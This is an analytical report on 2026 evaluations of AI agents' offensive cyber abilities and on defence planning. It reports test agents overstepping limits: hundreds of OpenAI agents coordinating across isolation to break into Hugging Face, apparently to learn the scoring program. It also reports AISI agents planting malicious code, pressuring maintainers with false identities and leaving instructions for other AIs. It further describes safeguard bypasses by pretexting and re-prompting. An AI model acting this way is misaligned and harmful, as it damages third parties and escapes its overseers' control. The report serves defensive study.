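OpenAI also uses the word, for the browser and operating system that Astra broke into in its expert-led tests. This is closer to Irregular's sense, but the outcome was the opposite. The products, settings or help from the testers may have differed. A report can avoid this problem by stating which protections were on, which were off, and the patch date.

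The word also appears in OpenAI's Critical threshold, which includes a condition about carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI's September announcement gave no example of such an attack. According to Constantin, AISI believes its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy partly supplies the missing example, because the agents received only an objective and developed new techniques to reach it. Two parts of the condition remain in doubt. The agents did not have to make the initial break-in because of the router fault, so the attack was not complete from start to finish, and OpenAI may have meant stronger protections by "hardened".

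### The strongest claim and two that go too far

The strongest claim that the evidence supports is roughly this:

GPT-6 Astra and a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra each gained administrative control of the research domain in one small simulated company network. They had no human help, and their cyber safeguards were off. The network had strong security controls, though some Windows protections were off, and it had no planted attack path. Nobody was defending it, and the models began with unintended access to internal services but no passwords. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and the pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, so each model's success rate under these conditions is probably above 75%.

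This result is still striking because it shows that models can find their own route through a carefully built network, which no evaluation with a planted route could have shown. Each qualification in the claim reflects something AISI did or did not test, so removing any of them would change its meaning.

Haigh names two conclusions that the evidence does not support. The first is that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The evidence supports "reliably" on only one network, and "any" would require success on many different networks, including some with cloud services and some that the model has to enter from outside.

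Zero Energy also doesn't show whether a model could evade a capable security team. The evaluation had no such team, so a noisy attack and a silent one would have received the same score. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects attacks like these to be detectable, but he warns that detection helps only if the defenders react in time. The median run took 15.4 hours, so an attack that starts in the evening could be over before the morning shift reads its alerts.

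## Comparing test results with attacks on real networks

Results from a range apply to a real network only to the extent that the range resembles it. On Zero Energy, as on AISI's earlier ranges, the agents started inside the network and faced no security staff. Some differences between ranges and real networks make real attacks harder and others make them easier, so a range score can overstate or understate how well an agent would do in a real attack.

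### What is harder on a real network

ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports an NCSC finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting a public-facing application, sending phishing messages to staff, misusing a valid account, or exploiting a remote-access service. A range that starts the agent inside the network skips this initial access stage, and a range without simulated employees cannot test phishing.

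Real networks may also have security staff watching them, though how much they notice varies widely. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two tests that human attackers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran on critical infrastructure organisations at their request. At one, the testers took over several workstations, gained higher privileges and moved on to other systems without the security team noticing. At the other, the security team caught and isolated the first intrusion. The testers had to continue from an agreed position inside the network, and the team caught some of that activity too.

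Getting caught is a bigger setback for a real attacker than for an agent on a test range, which can start again on a fresh copy of the network. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts. With 50 fresh starts, it would succeed at least once 99.5% of the time. Now suppose each failed attempt carries a 20% chance that the defenders notice and shut the agent out for good. Each attempt then ends in success 10% of the time and in expulsion 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2). Even with unlimited attempts, the agent would get in only about 36% of the time (10/(10 + 18)).

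Real networks are also larger and messier than test ranges, and many rely on cloud services to manage their accounts. Access alone does not cause harm. A run on a range ends when the agent obtains the flag, but a thief still has to find something valuable and get it out, and an extortionist has to cause enough disruption that the victim pays.

### What is easier on a real network

Many real systems are weaker than the ones testers build to challenge the best models, and criminals can look for the easiest targets. ITPro's summary of the NCSC's findings mentions default passwords, exposed services, and old industrial equipment that nobody meant to connect to the internet.

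Attackers can also try many targets. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues that skilled human attackers were scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scans. He says computing power is now cheap enough for agents to examine an obscure company's custom software and forgotten websites as carefully as a bank's.

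Attackers can run many agents at once and step in when one gets stuck. They also have no fixed token budget, and if they fail against one company, they can try another.

### Whether ranges overstate or understate the danger

People who think ranges overstate the danger can point out that ranges leave out stages of a real attack, and that the success rates of all the stages multiply. Suppose an agent takes over a range in 90% of its runs, but against real companies it gains a first foothold only 30% of the time, avoids being stopped in 40% of those cases, and steals something in 60% of the cases that remain. Its success rate per company is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 6.5%. The NCSC's account of recent attacks also supports caution about range results. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the agency found that the tools did not give attackers any ability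 that ordinary attackers lacked.

People can accept all of those numbers and still think that test ranges understate the danger. An attacker who uses the agent against 1,000 companies should expect to rob about 65 of them, and could rob more by choosing weak companies, helping the agent with difficult steps and switching to a better model when one appears.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a company wants to know its own risk and a government has to consider the total number of victims. The main fact they disagree on is how often real defenders stop an attack before it does harm, which very few experiments have tested.

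### ARTEMIS on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents against ten professionals on a large university's live computer science networks, which have about 8,000 machines. The study was led from Stanford. Every participant had a student's level of access and about ten hours to find and report flaws. The professionals received $2,000 each.

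The researchers built a harness called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, up to eight at a time in this study. A separate component checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity.

| Participant | Valid reports | Score |
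|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, and the one who beat it had researched the network before the official start. ARTEMIS would have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone, so its result does not depend much on how the researchers combined the points. However, the scoring formula deducts no points for false reports, which waste a real client's time. Each version also ran only once, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are too small for statistical tests.

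The study's most quotable cost, $18 an hour, is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the study's $60 figure for a professional.

Two harnesses that performed about equally on puzzles differed widely on the live network. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a plainer harness, a gap of about one task. On the live network, the same model scored almost three times as many points in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. A short puzzle on one machine doesn't require an agent to keep track of many leads for hours. On the live network, CyAgent marked its work complete in under two hours and Codex in under 20 minutes.

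The live network also exposed weaknesses that puzzles rarely test. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS could not operate properly. ARTEMIS also reported failed logins as successful because it misread the server's reply. But it broke into one old server that none of the professionals could, because their web browsers would not open the server's outdated page.

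The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the experiment provides no evidence about getting past defenders. The results support the view that real networks are often weak. Every professional found at least one flaw that gave administrator-level control, even though the university scans its systems for flaws every month. The models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models would achieve on the same network.

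### Twenty attacks against AI defenders

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested attacking agents against active defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 20 attacks on two ranges, imitating five known state hacking groups. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work. The defender had 30 minutes to secure the network, and then the attacker had about five and a half hours.

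| | Enterprise range | Military range |
|---|---|---|
| Network | About 20 machines with few internal barriers | About 15 machines in two organisations, split into isolated segments |
| Recorded outcome | 10 compromised | 9 defended, 1 stalemate |
| Machines lost by Opus 4.6 | 2 to 8 (average 4.6) | None |
| Machines lost by alias2-mini | 6 to 12 (average 9.8) | None in four runs, 2 in one |
| Time needed by an AI attacker with no defender | About 4 hours | About 48 hours |

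The figures in the last row come from the team's earlier work on the same ranges. Based on those figures, an attacker with five and a half hours and no defenders to face would probably have taken the enterprise range and failed on the military one. The 20 runs therefore do not show that the defenders changed any outcome.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that only the network's layout determined who won. That goes too far, because they tested just two networks, which differed in more than layout. For example, the enterprise range had passwords left in place on its security tools, and the attackers used any the defender had not changed. Adding internal barriers to the enterprise range, and changing nothing else, would be a better test of the effect of layout.

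The difference between the ranges is also less clear than it looks. Under the study's criteria, an attack succeeds if it takes at least three machines or gains control of the domain. One of the ten attacks recorded as compromises on the enterprise range took only two firewalls, which meets neither condition. On the military range, one attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended, and the researchers still recorded a successful defence.

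The defender's quality seemed to affect how much the attacker gained. As the defender on the enterprise range, Opus 4.6 lost fewer machines than alias2-mini against each of the five imitated groups. If the two were equally good, one or the other would win all five comparisons by chance about 6% of the time.

Changing the passwords beforehand made more difference than detecting the attack. The fastest detection took eight minutes, but that defender still went on to lose 12 machines, including its own. In another run, the attacker controlled the whole domain within 84 minutes and the defender never noticed.

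AI defenders can act more freely on a range than on a real network. A company cannot let software change every password or shut down a service without considering what might stop working. One defender in the study caused five incidents through its own security changes, and others locked themselves out of machines. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warns that such constraints may make it hard for automated defence to keep up with automated attack.

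The study also shows that comparing ranges by whether they have defenders can be misleading, because unchanged passwords can make a defended network easier to break into than an undefended one. Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, which had no defenders, but it took control of the domain in several of the study's defended runs.

### Why evasion scores have stayed flat

Irregular separately measures how well models avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on these evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra succeeded in every attempt at Irregular's other short tasks. This is the best evidence that models have become better at breaking in but not at avoiding detection.

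Astra never solved two of the 22 short tasks, and both must be evasion tasks because it had a perfect score on all the others. The 52% average may combine tasks that Astra solves reliably with others that it cannot do at all. Irregular does not give the number of evasion tasks, so a single new technique might raise the average considerably. One possible reason for the lack of progress is that developers can easily reward a model for capturing a flag, but it is harder to check whether the model stayed hidden.

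None of the attacking agents in Balassone and colleagues' study disguised its traffic or removed its traces, even when imitating a group known for stealth, and most revealed themselves by scanning the network or guessing passwords. But in eight of the ten enterprise runs, the agent took over the defender's own management software and its commands looked like ordinary administration, which can make an agent hard to detect even when it uses none of the usual methods of evasion.

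Help Net Security reports that criminals' agents also currently favour speed over stealth. Roth points out that an alert may arrive within seconds, but deciding to take an important system offline can still take an hour. An organisation that responds slowly is therefore not much safer against an agent with a low evasion score.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations (BNO News, *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks*, 2025). The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in a handful of times in each attack.

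The attackers had to deceive the model to get its help. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* explains that they posed as a security company carrying out defensive tests. Tests on ranges often don't include this obstacle, because testers have the model's safeguards switched off.

No model finished the range The Last Ones until April 2026, which suggests that a 2025 model could not have completed such an intrusion alone. The campaign does not contradict that, because people were involved in every attack. The AI's share of the work does not show how much it could have done without them, since the 10–20% done by people may have included the decisions on which the attacks depended.

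Range tests did not show how useful an unreliable agent could be. If people working with AI had a 10% chance of breaking into each of 30 independent targets, they would have a 96% chance of breaking into at least one. Claude also invented passwords during the campaign, an error similar to ARTEMIS's false logins. The attackers could tolerate such mistakes because they had many targets and people checking the results.

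Counting the techniques an attacker uses would not have revealed the danger either. In a later analysis of malicious users, Anthropic gave this campaign its maximum risk score because an agent coordinated the work, although the attackers used about as many techniques as attackers it rated medium-risk. A month after the original report, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* still considered fully autonomous attacks out of reach, because attackers needed human operators, special tools or ways around the safeguards. That was a fair reading of the evidence in late 2025, but events in 2026 have made it outdated.

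### Test agents that attacked real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly, it appeared, to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

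The incident is stronger evidence than any range result that agents can break into a working company. Earlier tests had shown that models could attack networks and that they sometimes looked for shortcuts to the answer. But testers usually run each attempt separately, so their scores did not measure what hundreds of cooperating agents might do. The incident is weaker evidence of what ordinary criminals could do, because few of them could run 1,200 agents on a leading developer's newest models.

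AISI had its own incident later that month. According to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, it noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July while testing models including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It found 19 malicious actions in 10 of the 122 runs by two models. In one case, agents tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainers into accepting the code. Agents also left instructions where they expected other AI systems to find and follow them.

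AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had escaped from a closed environment. It had also arranged for the model providers' cyber safeguards to be switched off. It admitted that these choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but said it had not expected anything so extensive or severe.

AISI's existing benchmarks could not have predicted the deception because their test networks contain no people to deceive. The incident is better evidence of what agents will try than of what they can achieve, since CyberScoop describes attempts but does not report that the maintainers accepted the code.

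An incident at Irregular on 29 July provides more evidence about ability. A configuration error gave OpenAI's models internet access during a capture-the-flag test, and they broke into a real website they mistook for part of the exercise. At one point they found and used login details for the site. The same methods therefore worked on a practice target and a live one, but a single website, possibly poorly protected, is weak evidence about others.

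### Attacks on governments in late 2026

On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing harness that connects to models from outside providers, since at least August. The FBI found that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

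CISA followed with an alert on 30 November. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the agency had responded to many incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA did not give the number of incidents or name the federal agencies. It found that the tools increased the speed and scale of attacks, but that attackers still used the same methods and exploited the same weaknesses.

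These alerts show that attackers use agents against governments, but not that an agent was behind any particular breach in the news. For several of the best-known cases, there is little public evidence that one was.

| Target | What officials have confirmed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies' platform for searching public sources | An intrusion; no disruption of classified systems | Whether the attackers used ARTEX; how they got in; who they were |
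| UK Department for Work and Pensions | A deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access | Which AI tools the attackers used, if any; who they were; whether they took any data |
| Canada's export-permit system | A breach affecting 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents | Which AI tools the attackers used and how much they relied on them |

IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* attributes the link between ARTEX and the US intelligence breach to the news outlet Nextgov. The FBI's warning about the tool appeared 11 days before the breach became public, but this timing is not evidence that the attackers used it.

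Britain's pensions department at first confirmed only that it had been deliberately attacked. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that the department found no evidence that personal details had been compromised. Two days after that confirmation, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK rightly cautions that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding.

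Canadian officials also said only that the activity on their networks "appears" to come from attackers using AI tools. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* includes the word "suspected" in its text but not in its headline.

The clearest claim of a nearly autonomous attack on a government comes from Taiwan. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed such an attack in July. Over about four days, agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. Tenable sells security products, so the ministry's own findings would be better evidence than the company's summary.

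Press reports have also described attempted break-ins as successful. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says that attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems by compromising a backup service. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that this is the number of customers whose systems the attackers tried to sign in to.

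### How investigators can tell that an agent was involved

An attack by an agent can look much like one by a person, because both use the same methods and tools. Speed is a clue, but ordinary scripts are fast too. In Balassone and colleagues' experiments, the agents used the same techniques in the early stages whichever group they were imitating. Investigators may therefore learn little from early activity about who sent an agent, even when they know an agent carried out the attack.

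Records from the agent itself are much better evidence. Amazon captured agent activity on decoy systems between 3 October and 5 November, but had only moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved. It also could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on other systems. Those claims need the same checks as an agent's claims in a test.

Rising incident counts are weaker evidence. BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks* cites a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, many of which saw breach activity rise by 30–100% from a year earlier. Attackers had begun using ARTEX by then, but BetaKit mentions another possible cause: two newly discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. The survey alone doesn't show how much either contributed to the rise.

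### What benchmarks predicted about these attacks

The most publicised tests use the newest models against difficult targets, while the attacks that governments describe have mostly used less advanced models against easier ones. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that the FBI examined ARTEX systems controlled by attackers and found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. These showed no visible resistance to requests presented as penetration testing. The FBI also found ARTEX particularly effective against overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and old services. A forecast based only on the best model's score on a hardened range would have missed this combination of cheap models and overlooked systems.

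Less prominent benchmarks came closer to real attacks. CISA's list of tools that attackers use includes HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI, and the NCSC's includes RedAmon. Yu and colleagues tested all three, among other agents, against known flaws. With exploit templates, the three broke into 74–90% of the targets. This was good evidence that freely available harnesses could break into badly maintained systems, although the tests used Gemini 3 Pro and attackers may use cheaper models.

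Even this test concentrated on published software flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC found that the agents were mostly exploiting default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems, and weaknesses in the interfaces that let programs exchange data. Such a benchmark leaves most of these out. It also doesn't measure persistence across thousands of organisations, which the NCSC considers a large part of the threat.

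Researchers cannot yet calculate a success rate for real attacks as they can for a benchmark. The Vanguard USA reports an estimate by the security firm CrowdStrike that one Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, but does not give the total number of targets the group attacked. The group's success rate would be 70% if it attacked 200 targets, but only 0.7% if it attacked 20,000. For the backup service's customers, the public figure counts attempted attacks, not successful ones. Anthropic's 2025 report comes closest to giving both numbers, with about 30 targets and a "small number" of successes.

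## Using measured baselines to plan defence

Defenders have to decide which protections to put in place, in what order and by when. The safest starting point is an attack that a test has shown to be possible, plus a margin for whatever the test left out and for progress before the next review. Planning from a supposed limit on what models can do is riskier, because tests cannot establish such a limit and a wrong guess leaves systems unprotected. A company that relied on AISI's prediction about Zero Energy and put off securing its internal network until 2027 would have been wrong before the year ended.

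A measured baseline shows what an agent can do under the test's conditions, but not how likely it is to break into a particular company. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Nobody has measured that share, so a defender has to estimate it separately.

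The margin should be based on evidence of how quickly results change. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 36% as long as its predecessor's. Another improvement of that size would cut the fastest run from just over five hours to just under two, so a company might plan its response for an attack of that length.

Like a ceiling, the margin still limits the level of attack the plan covers. It differs from a ceiling because it has an expiry date, and because a sensible plan includes ways to limit the damage if the margin turns out to be too small.

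### Lead time

Developers who keep a model on their own servers can monitor its use, block requests and ban customers. Attackers can avoid those controls once an equally capable open-weight model is available, so defenders have until then to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates this lead time by matching each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar performance, then comparing their release dates.

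| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the longer gap on ranges weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

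OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Mathrubhumi. If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, comparable ones would appear between early January and early April 2027. At the older lag of 6 to 10 months, they would appear between March and July. Haigh cites a lag of 4 to 6 months, which would put them no later than early March, but he forecasts only that they will probably appear "during 2027". That wider forecast is easier to defend, because AISI cautions that its lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Astra was a further jump.

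Defenders can check the estimate against an earlier model. AISI reported Mythos Preview's results in April 2026, so the same lag implies that an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November. If later tests show that none had appeared by then, the estimated date for Astra's equivalent should be later too.

Until then, it makes sense to plan for January, because being ready early is better than being late. For example, a company that starts an eight-month replacement of an old remote-access server in December 2026 will finish in August 2027, later than any of these dates. It therefore needs a temporary measure by January, such as taking the old server offline or putting it behind a virtual private network (VPN), which admits only approved users.

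Some attackers won't have to wait for an open-weight model. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports an NCSC finding that attackers combine penetration testing harnesses with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The lead time is therefore only an estimate of when anyone can use Astra's abilities without restriction.

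Price matters as well as ability. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, a range run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, which could make up for a much lower success rate. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

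### Which stages AI makes cheaper

A date does not show which protections to improve. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) address this by examining the resources an attacker needs. They argue that the main danger is AI sharply reducing the effort needed for attack stages that used to require rare expertise or months of work, such as finding a zero-day.

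Researchers began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types of attack, including phishing and malware. For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or skill from attackers. They used timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage is relative to the others. They then tested a model on tasks that require the skills needed at those bottlenecks. Defenders should expect the biggest change where a stage is demanding for people and a model can do it well, and little change where the stage was already easy, even if a model does it well.

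The method is still useful, but its first results are out of date. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It succeeded on 40% of those that tested operational security, which includes avoiding discovery, but on only 6.25% of those that tested exploitation. Irregular later found the opposite pattern in GPT-6 Astra, which was much better at exploitation than at evasion. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them does not measure progress. However, a defender who still relied on the 2025 ranking would be preparing for the wrong strengths.

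Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how much time and expertise a model saves, but their published results are success rates. These show which stages might take less time or expertise, but not how much less. To find out, a tester would have to time people doing the same stage with and without the model.

### Turning benchmark scores into expected harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, go further and estimate the harm in dollars. Their study, led by the non-profit SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the same basic form:

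expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One method divides an attack into stages, such as gaining access and moving between machines, and gives each stage a chance of success, assuming that the attacker must complete every stage. The starting values come from past attacks in which AI played little or no part. Experts then estimate how each value would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The benchmarks are Cybench and BountyBench, which is a set of 40 real flaws from programs that pay researchers for reporting them. A computer simulation repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the overall estimate is.

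The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine risk models and decreased it in the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware against large companies. The decreases are weak evidence that large companies face less risk, because the estimates came from a language model standing in for experts. It often gave narrower ranges than the starting data, which lowered the averages.

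Murray and colleagues used human experts for only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. The nine experts expected AI to increase total harm much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. Murray and colleagues also left out any improvement in defence and assumed that attackers can get round the AI provider's safeguards. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions but think their models can help to rank risks.

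Cybench is also nearing saturation, so a stronger AI system could raise the estimated risk only slightly. Anyone using this method now needs harder benchmarks and new expert estimates for them. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, this field is based on only a small number of publications.

### A worked attack chain

A company can use the same structure with its own estimates. In this invented example, each figure is the chance that an attack gets through a stage after completing the earlier ones.

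| Stage | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a first foothold | 0.30 | 0.15–0.60 |
| Takes control of important systems | 0.60 | 0.40–0.90 |
| Avoids being stopped in time | 0.50 | 0.25–1.00 |
| Causes serious harm | 0.80 | 0.64–1.00 |

Multiplying the best estimates gives a 7.2% chance that an attack succeeds (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). The company then compares four possible improvements.

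| Improvement | Change at its stage | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.2% |
| Remove unneeded internet-facing services | 0.30 to 0.15 | 3.6% |
| Separate administrator accounts and divide the network | 0.60 to 0.40 | 4.8% |
| Isolate suspicious machines faster | 0.50 to 0.20 | 2.9% |
| Keep tested backups | 0.80 to 0.60 | 5.4% |

Faster isolation helps most because it cuts the total by the largest proportion, 60%. Removing services halves the total, while backups reduce it by a quarter, even though removing services lowers its stage by 15 percentage points and backups lower theirs by 20.

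The total chance ranges from about 1%, with every input at the bottom of its range, to 54%, with every input at the top. If the errors are independent, all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. Treating each range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale then gives a combined range of roughly 2.4% to 21%. The foothold and response estimates each account for about 41% of the combined variance, so the company should measure those two first.

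The ranking of improvements is more stable than the total, because halving the chance of a foothold halves the total whatever the other three values are. A model with unreliable totals can therefore still help set priorities, provided that the company has a fair idea of how much each improvement changes the stage it targets.

Zero Energy mainly tested the second stage, because its agents started inside the network. If a stronger agent always took control of the important systems, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 7.2% to 12%. If it also worked so fast that defenders stopped it only 20% of the time, the chance would reach 19%. Separating accounts might then help less than the table suggests, while keeping attackers out and responding quickly would matter more.

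More frequent attacks can cancel out an improvement in defence. If each attack has a 7.2% chance of success, ten independent attacks a year give a 53% chance of at least one success. Removing services and isolating machines faster would together cut the chance per attack to 1.4% and the yearly chance to about 13%. If cheap agents then made attacks five times as common, the yearly chance would rise to 52%.

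### AISI's test of its own cloud platform

Testing a company's own systems can replace some of these guesses. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of the institute's research platform. The copy held no real data but had the same defences as the live version. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data or steal login details.

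The teams tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. This method was the easiest to set up and reported the most serious problems, but many were less serious than reported, impossible to exploit, or deliberate design choices. Experienced engineers had to sort through them, so this method took the most human time overall.

In the other two methods, the model attacked the running system, either as an autonomous agent or under a security researcher who approved each action. Both methods found a mistake in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to reach other people's work and data without those people clicking on anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack using less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

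A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, with software on the machines and a scanner for the cloud environment, flagged unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to assume other credentials. Without the exercise, AISI might have counted both systems as protection against an agent. The case study does not give the time from the first suspicious action to the first alert, which a company should record so that it can plan its response.

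AISI's platform is a single, unusual system, and AISI was reporting on its own work, so the result does not show how many flaws other organisations would find. But every model AISI used found something worth fixing. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems.

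The company also needs to restrict what the agents can do, as AISI's earlier incident with real people and organisations showed. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) recommends running them in an isolated test environment with only the permissions they need. It warns that an outside AI service may receive the company's source code and other sensitive information. Before the company looks for more flaws, it should also have a process for discarding false reports and fixing the cause of a whole class of flaws.

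### Estimating what the runs have missed

Once several runs in a row find nothing new, the tester has to decide whether to continue. The Good-Turing estimate, developed by Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, uses the discoveries that have appeared only once:

chance that the next run finds a new path ≈ paths found exactly once / number of runs

Suppose 50 runs each report at most one attack path. Together they find 18 different paths, five of which appear only once. The next run then has about a 5/50, or 10%, chance of finding a new one.

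To see why, we can hold back each run in turn and treat it as the next one. A held-back run adds a new path if it found one that no other run found, and five of the 50 runs did. If a run can report several paths, the formula gives the expected number of new paths in the next run.

Five is a small count, and treating it as an ordinary proportion gives a rough 95% range of 3% to 22%. The estimate also doesn't show how many paths remain undiscovered. Ten that each turn up in 1% of runs would give the same 10% chance as 100 that each turn up in 0.1%.

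The result can still help set a budget. If a run costs £150, the next new path will cost about £1,500 in tokens, plus the time to check it. A company protecting payment data might consider that cheap, while one testing an internal noticeboard might stop testing.

The estimate applies only to that agent, with that budget, on that version of the system. A stronger model may find paths that the first agent could never have found, as happened when Mozilla changed models and found hundreds more flaws in Firefox. If runs stop at their first success, an agent may also keep taking easy paths and not reach harder ones. Once the company has fixed the 18 known paths, it should start counting again, because the agent may then find others.

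### The NCSC's advice and the evidence for it

In December 2026, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Haigh's response to Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he acknowledges none of the advice is new but says it has become more urgent. Most of the evidence for this urgency comes from other tests and real attacks, not from Zero Energy.

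| Advice | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| Remove unnecessary internet access; know what is connected and who owns it | Four routes, including public-facing applications and remote services, began 88% of incidents at large organisations |
| Fix vulnerabilities within hours | Three freely available harnesses with exploit templates broke into 74–90% of targets with known flaws |
| Monitor continuously and respond quickly | GPT-6 Astra's evasion score was only 52%, but some real intruders gained privileged access in under three hours |
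| Be able to isolate and restore systems while essential services continue | One AI defender detected an attack in eight minutes and still lost 12 machines |
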